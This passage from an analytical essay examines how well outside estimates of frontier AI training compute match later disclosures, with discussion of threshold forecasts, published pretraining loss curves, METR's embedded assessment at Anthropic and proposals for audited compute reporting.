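The table adds two earlier cases in which an estimate or forecast came before the developer disclosed information. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the disclosed figure is calculated from settings that DeepSeek later published. The ratio is the estimate divided by the disclosed value, so a ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Model and quantity | Outside estimate | Later disclosure | Ratio |
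|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL compute | 6e23 FLOP | 6e21 to 1.6e22 FLOP | 40 to 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, total | About 1e26 FLOP, as the correction implies | Below 1e26 FLOP; a few tens of millions of dollars | Above 1, and perhaps 3 to 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 series, pretraining | 3e26 FLOP | Below 1e26 FLOP including RL, if these are among "most" models | Above 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, total | More than GPT-5 | OpenAI's largest-ever training run | None, but the direction was probably right |

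Only DeepSeek's disclosure is detailed enough to show what the outside estimate got wrong, which was the number of attempts in each training step. Anthropic gave limits for the Claude models, so outsiders can't tell whether they misjudged the chips, the number format, the model's size or the amount of data.

The ratios also measure different things, so their average would have little meaning. The largest is for RL alone, which was a small part of DeepSeek's training.

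### Testing methods on hidden values

Researchers can test an estimation method without waiting for secretive developers to disclose their figures. They can take a model with published details, hide the value they want to estimate, apply the method and compare the result with the true figure. They can repeat this for any well-documented model.

Epoch AI tested its benchmark method this way, and Nikolić did the same for text memorisation. The table of token ratios above is a crude test of the same kind. The result depends heavily on what the tester hides. Nikolić's method recovers a dense model's size fairly well, but guessing the amount of training data from a model's size can be off by a factor of 35.

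Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, dealt with missing details on a much larger scale. They estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. The site has a field for emissions, but developers have filled it in for less than 0.2% of its entries. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the models into three tiers:

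- Tier 1 models have enough published detail to check an estimate in more than one way.
- Tier 2 models have some of the details, and the researchers filled the gaps with patterns from Tier 1.
- Tier 3 models have few or no usable details, so the estimates rest on general assumptions.

A hidden-value test suits this design well. A researcher can hide a detail of a Tier 1 model, treat the model as Tier 2, and see how well the patterns recover the missing number. But the test would measure reliability only for models that resemble Tier 1, and it is harder to know whether a developer's models do when the developer publishes less about them.

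If no emissions or energy figure is available, Wang and colleagues start from training compute. Their full equation includes the number of chips and a utilisation factor, but both cancel out, leaving:

emissions ≈ FLOP × (chip power ÷ chip speed) × data-centre overhead × lost time × carbon per unit of electricity

Data-centre overhead covers cooling and other equipment, and lost time covers restarts and debugging. Utilisation cancels because the equation assumes that a chip working at half speed draws half its rated power. Real chips draw considerable power while they wait for data, so the equation could understate emissions from low-utilisation work such as RL. The number of chips cancels because twice as many chips finish the same work in half the time, which is a sounder assumption.

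Wang and colleagues estimate total emissions at about 60,000 metric tons, plus or minus 24,000. That 40% uncertainty would be small for a single model, but it is large for a sum over thousands. If each model's estimate could be off by a factor of 3, but the errors were independent and the models were of similar size, the errors would nearly cancel and the total would be uncertain by only a percent or two. The wide range suggests that a few large models account for most of the total, that many estimates share the same assumptions, or both.

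Shared assumptions are a problem for closed models too. If outsiders wrongly assume that Anthropic trains in an 8-bit format, they will overestimate every Claude model's training compute when they calculate it from the chips used. Averaging ten such estimates would not remove the error, and anyone comparing them with later disclosures would seem to find ten errors instead of one.

### Why these cases can't give a general error rate

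All three cases with a ratio were overestimates, but three cases are too few to show that outsiders usually guess too high. Even if they were a random sample of independent estimates, up to 63% of all outside estimates could still be too low, using a standard 95% confidence limit.

These cases aren't a random sample either. Anthropic chose when to speak and which mistakes to correct, and it gave upper limits, which can reveal overestimates but not underestimates. If someone had guessed 1e25 FLOP for a Claude model that took 9e25, the guess would have been nine times too low, yet McCandlish's statement would have seemed to confirm it. The estimates in the table come from different people using different methods, so the errors in one are weak evidence of the accuracy of another.

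Anthropic has a stake in how people read the figure. When it supported California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 1e26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 1e25. McCandlish said that the higher threshold could exclude some capable models from the rules and had already excluded an incident involving Hugging Face. A disclosure that most new Claude models fall below 1e26 FLOP strongly supports that position. Low compute also makes Anthropic look efficient shortly before its planned stock-market listing.

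These interests don't make the statement false. A company about to sell shares takes a legal risk if it misleads the public, and many of Anthropic's employees would know the real numbers. The change Anthropic proposes would also bring more of its own models under regulation, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a motive to persuade can influence which facts a company releases, and Anthropic published a limit for "most" models but no figure for its largest one.

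McCandlish expects a larger effect on Anthropic because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data. If he is right, outsiders who judge Claude by the efficiency of other companies' models will overestimate its compute, but the same methods could be about right for OpenAI or Google. It is therefore risky to apply the result to other companies.

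## Will outside estimates become more or less accurate?

The few past disclosures aren't enough to calculate an error rate, but combining the uncertainty in each part of an estimate gives a rough idea of how far off it could be. Suppose outsiders estimate that a hypothetical closed model used 5e25 FLOP of pretraining compute, and the true figure is within a factor of 2 of that. This is about as accurate as such estimates get. The chip-based range for GPT-4.5 was only slightly narrower, even though the evidence about OpenAI's hardware was unusually detailed.

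The outsiders then have to add reinforcement learning (RL), which might have taken between 0.1 and 2 times the pretraining compute. If they also count the compute that went into the model's teachers and synthetic data, that could add up to another 2 times the pretraining compute.

| What the total includes | Assumed size | Lowest total (FLOP) | Highest total (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
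| Pretraining | 5e25, within a factor of 2 | 2.5e25 | 1e26 | 4 |
| RL as well | 0.1 to 2 times pretraining | 2.75e25 | 3e26 | 11 |
| Teachers and synthetic data as well | 0 to 2 times pretraining | 2.75e25 | 5e26 | 18 |

The real ranges could be wider. Llama 4 Behemoth took 17 times as much pretraining compute as Maverick, its student. At that ratio, the highest total in the last row would be 2e27 FLOP, more than 70 times the lowest.

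But the elevenfold range also assumes that the guesses about pretraining and RL are both wrong in the same direction. If the two errors are independent, the square-root calculation used for GPT-4.5 gives a range of about 5.5-fold, from 3.9e25 to 2.1e26 FLOP. That is narrower than the ninefold range Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" estimate. It still includes the American threshold of 1e26, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was above it.

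### Which of these errors could shrink?

Better evidence could narrow the ranges for pretraining and RL. The range for teachers and synthetic data depends partly on whether analysts choose to count them, and two analysts could disagree about that even if they knew every fact about a model. The next table shows how much each kind of progress would improve the estimate for the invented model.

| What changes | Lowest total (FLOP) | Highest total (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
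|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.75e25 | 5e26 | 18 |
| Analysts agree to leave out teachers and synthetic data | 2.75e25 | 3e26 | 11 |
| They also learn that RL took half as much compute as pretraining | 3.75e25 | 1.5e26 | 4 |
| Or they learn the exact pretraining compute, but nothing about RL | 5.5e25 | 1.5e26 | 2.7 |

Agreeing on a definition of training compute takes little work, but it removes the uncertainty about a disputed item only if analysts agree to leave that item out. If they follow the European Commission and count non-public synthetic data, they still have to find out how much compute was used to generate it, and outsiders may not even know which model did so.

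Evidence about hardware can narrow estimates of pretraining and RL compute together, because the same chips often do both. If outsiders know how many chips a developer used and for how long, each extra day they attribute to RL leaves one day less for pretraining. As with GPT-6 Astra, the total then lies within a 3.5-fold range if pretraining achieves 35% utilisation and RL 10%, or an almost twelvefold range if RL achieves only 3%. A few published measurements of RL utilisation would therefore improve estimates for many models.

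### Totals are easier to track than single runs

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute much better than the compute used to train any one model. Epoch AI's high estimate for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was less than twice its low estimate, while the highest plausible share of a year's compute for a single training run was 12.5 times the lowest.

Total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the compute used in a single training run, because chips leave records outside the company that uses them. A few manufacturers sell most of the chips, many are shipped across borders, and they are housed in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. A training run leaves less outside evidence, and may leave none if it shares a site with other work.

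Epoch AI keeps adding to its data on total AI computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second. Epoch AI has also started to track chip imports by country, and finds that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

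Import figures show where chips arrived, but a company in one country can rent chips in another. Growth in new capacity may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Counting chips by their arithmetic speed also becomes less informative as RL grows, because generating rollouts depends heavily on memory speed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, chips can improve much more at running models than in FLOP/s, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure this. Two fleets with the same total FLOP/s could therefore produce very different numbers of rollouts, and the utilisation DeepSeek achieved on H800s may poorly predict utilisation during RL on newer chips.

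Better estimates of a company's total compute spending won't necessarily lead to better estimates for single models. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. An outsider who had tracked the spending perfectly and assumed that training runs grew in proportion would have made a worse estimate each year.

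### Trends drawn from the models that still have estimates

When the largest models drop out of the data, estimated growth in compute can slow even if actual growth hasn't. Suppose the largest closed models use four times as much compute as the largest open-weight ones, and compute for both quadruples every year. If outsiders can no longer estimate the closed models, a chart of the largest known model switches to the open-weight ones and shows no growth that year. After that, the chart shows the correct growth rate again, but its values stay at a quarter of the true level.

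Forecasts of how many models will pass a legal threshold have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. It assumes that the compute of the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and that other models will be distributed below that run in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. It then applies this distribution to the number of notable models expected each year.

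That number comes from models with compute estimates. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable base models had one. Epoch AI concluded that leaving out the other 26 mattered little, because the number of models with estimates had been growing by 18% a year and the total number of notable models by only 12%. At those rates, there would be 155 notable models in 2030, and 140 of them would have estimates.

For the counts to converge, the share of notable models with an estimate would have to rise from 63% to 90%. Costa's sample suggests that the share is falling for closed models, since only eight of the 27 had an estimate and none of those released in 2026 did. If the overall share stayed at 63%, about 97 of the 155 notable models in 2030 would have estimates.

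The accuracy of outside counts also depends on which models lack estimates. Suppose 20 of 100 models exceed a compute threshold, and outsiders can estimate only six of those 20 but 72 of the 80 smaller ones. About 8% of the models with estimates are then above the threshold. Applying that share to all 100 models gives about eight above it, when the real number is 20.

Forecasters can instead overcount the models above a compute threshold if they fill the gaps by extending a trend. Anyone who assumed in 2025 that the compute of Anthropic's next models would grow as fast as that of the largest runs would have put too many of them above 1e26 FLOP. The projection also depends heavily on the compute estimate for the largest run. If the true figure is a third of that estimate, the projections for all the other models fall by the same factor, and a model projected at 2e26 FLOP drops to about 7e25,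 below the 1e26 threshold.

The first date in Epoch AI's forecast is weeks away, and outsiders will struggle to check its accuracy. The conservative scenario has about 10 models above 1e26 FLOP by 2027, and the aggressive one has about 80. With so few estimates for closed models released in 2026, the true count could fall almost anywhere in between. Forecasters could reduce the bias from leaving out unreported models by giving each one a wide range instead. Costa argues more generally that a forecast based on compute has to model the missing values explicitly. The resulting forecasts would look less precise because they would include uncertainty that was previously left out.

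### What the new loss curves add

Outsiders gained a new kind of evidence in late 2026. On November 22, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's losses.

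A developer measures loss by running a pretrained model on text it hasn't trained on and recording the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. A loss of 0.90 can also be expressed as a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens.

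The two companies' loss figures can't be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, according to 机器之心, but nobody thinks Claude 1 is the better model.

Loss is averaged over tokens, so it also depends on how a model divides text into them. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75. This could affect comparisons between one company's models too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

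oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, explains that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, as Cotra and colleagues calculated. The Anthropic figures that 机器之心 lists imply a fall of about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From April to November 2026, the rate was about 0.022 a year for released models, or 0.043 if the comparison ends with Anthropic's best internal model. Anthropic's loss therefore sped up by a factor of 2.4 at most, compared with about seven for OpenAI.

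Toby Ord, who studied the returns to RL, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change. Anthropic's milder acceleration doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI made very little pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and may have had more catching up to do.

Neither curve reflects RL. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Much of that gain came from RL (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

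These near-identical losses do help show which models share a base. They support Epoch AI's presumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. They also suggest that the three Sonnet models had a common base, in which case an estimator needs only one pretraining figure for all three. A change in loss between related models is harder to explain. The loss fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic kept training the same base model, but a new model trained with better methods could have produced the same drop.

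The loss figures can't be converted into estimates of training compute. GPT-4.5 took roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, going by the middle of each estimated range, and its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is another 0.115 lower. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.028, Astra would have needed about 13,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, or 3e30 FLOP. All of OpenAI's chips could have performed only about 1e28 FLOP in 2025. Unless much of the 0.115 drop is a measurement artefact, better data and methods must account for most of it.

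Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the size of such gains by training small models on combinations of public data and public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. They used benchmarks because loss wasn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. Their largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, ten million times less than 1e26, so the gains at the frontier could be quite different.

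If OpenAI and Anthropic published the compute for a few of the points on their curves, outsiders could estimate the compute of other models trained at about the same time with similar data and methods.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A developer could also show its data to a trusted outsider without publishing it. METR tried this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to hold around 15 interviews and study internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

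METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

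The public therefore learned that METR had seen data on training compute, but got no figures to check outside estimates against. Even full publication might not have settled what was driving the acceleration. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about them.

Under this arrangement, METR independently judged the risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with the same access could check outside compute estimates without disclosing the true values. For example, it could report that seven of ten estimates for a company's models were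 within a factor of 3 of the true values. This would give outsiders the error rate they now lack while revealing little to competitors about any one model.

### Audited reports of compute use

Dean and Larsen propose more regular reporting. A company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, recording the chip type, the time and, for research, the code and datasets involved. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the work into categories. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the share of compute in each category. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the report would include an estimate of the remaining error.

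The proposal is meant to verify that companies are slowing the development of more capable AI, so its categories separate work that improves capabilities from everything else. In its invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% to serve customers, while 7% sits idle. The 64% combines final training runs with experiments and data generation.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system isn't reliable enough, but argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to misreport. That figure is an estimate, since no company has tried the system. It also refers to error in how a company divides its compute among categories, not in a model's training compute. GPT-4.5's final run accounted for roughly 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so if the 6% applies to all of a company's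 compute, an audit could meet that standard and still put an entire frontier training run in the wrong category.

The reports would also use chip-hours and not FLOP, so outsiders would still have to guess the utilisation in RL.

The company's internal log would be much more useful than the published shares. An auditor could add up the entries for one model and publish its chip-hours for pretraining, RL and synthetic data, as Thomson Reuters came close to doing for Thomson 1. Dean and Larsen don't ask for this, but it would take little extra work once the log existed.

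### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

Companies are more willing to share such data than they were a year ago. Anthropic published its losses less than two weeks after OpenAI did, and released its limit on the compute of most 2026 models the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has linked his company's disclosure to an accord with the White House in which laboratories agreed to set safety standards. 机器之心 reports that both companies have also committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access.

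A small disclosure, such as the number format Anthropic trains in, could also correct many estimates at once. RL may become easier to estimate. As its growth slows, its share of training may stabilize, which would make figures from one generation of models a better guide to the next.

But so far companies have chosen what to reveal, and they can stop at any time. None of the recent disclosures includes a FLOP total for a leading closed model. Outsiders are worst at estimating RL and training on other models' outputs, and both have become more important. Kaplan expects that limits on pretraining loss, a safety measure based on the new data, would push developers to rely even more on RL. If so, the limits would make training compute harder to estimate.

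Faster progress also makes estimates based on benchmarks go out of date sooner. METR thinks the overall rate of improvement at Anthropic has doubled. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled too, comparing a new model with models a year older would overstate its compute by a factor of nine instead of three.

Outsiders also see the newest models late. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, which it released in November. By then its best internal model had reached 0.225. Even perfect estimates of every released model would therefore describe what the company could do some months earlier.

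Without further disclosure, estimates for individual closed models released in 2027 will probably be less accurate than the one for GPT-4.5, because RL and teacher models are likely to account for more of the compute and fewer training runs will occupy an entire site. Estimates of each company's total compute should continue to improve. Developers could reverse the trend for individual models by publishing a rounded FLOP total for each one, split between pretraining and RL, and explaining how they counted it.
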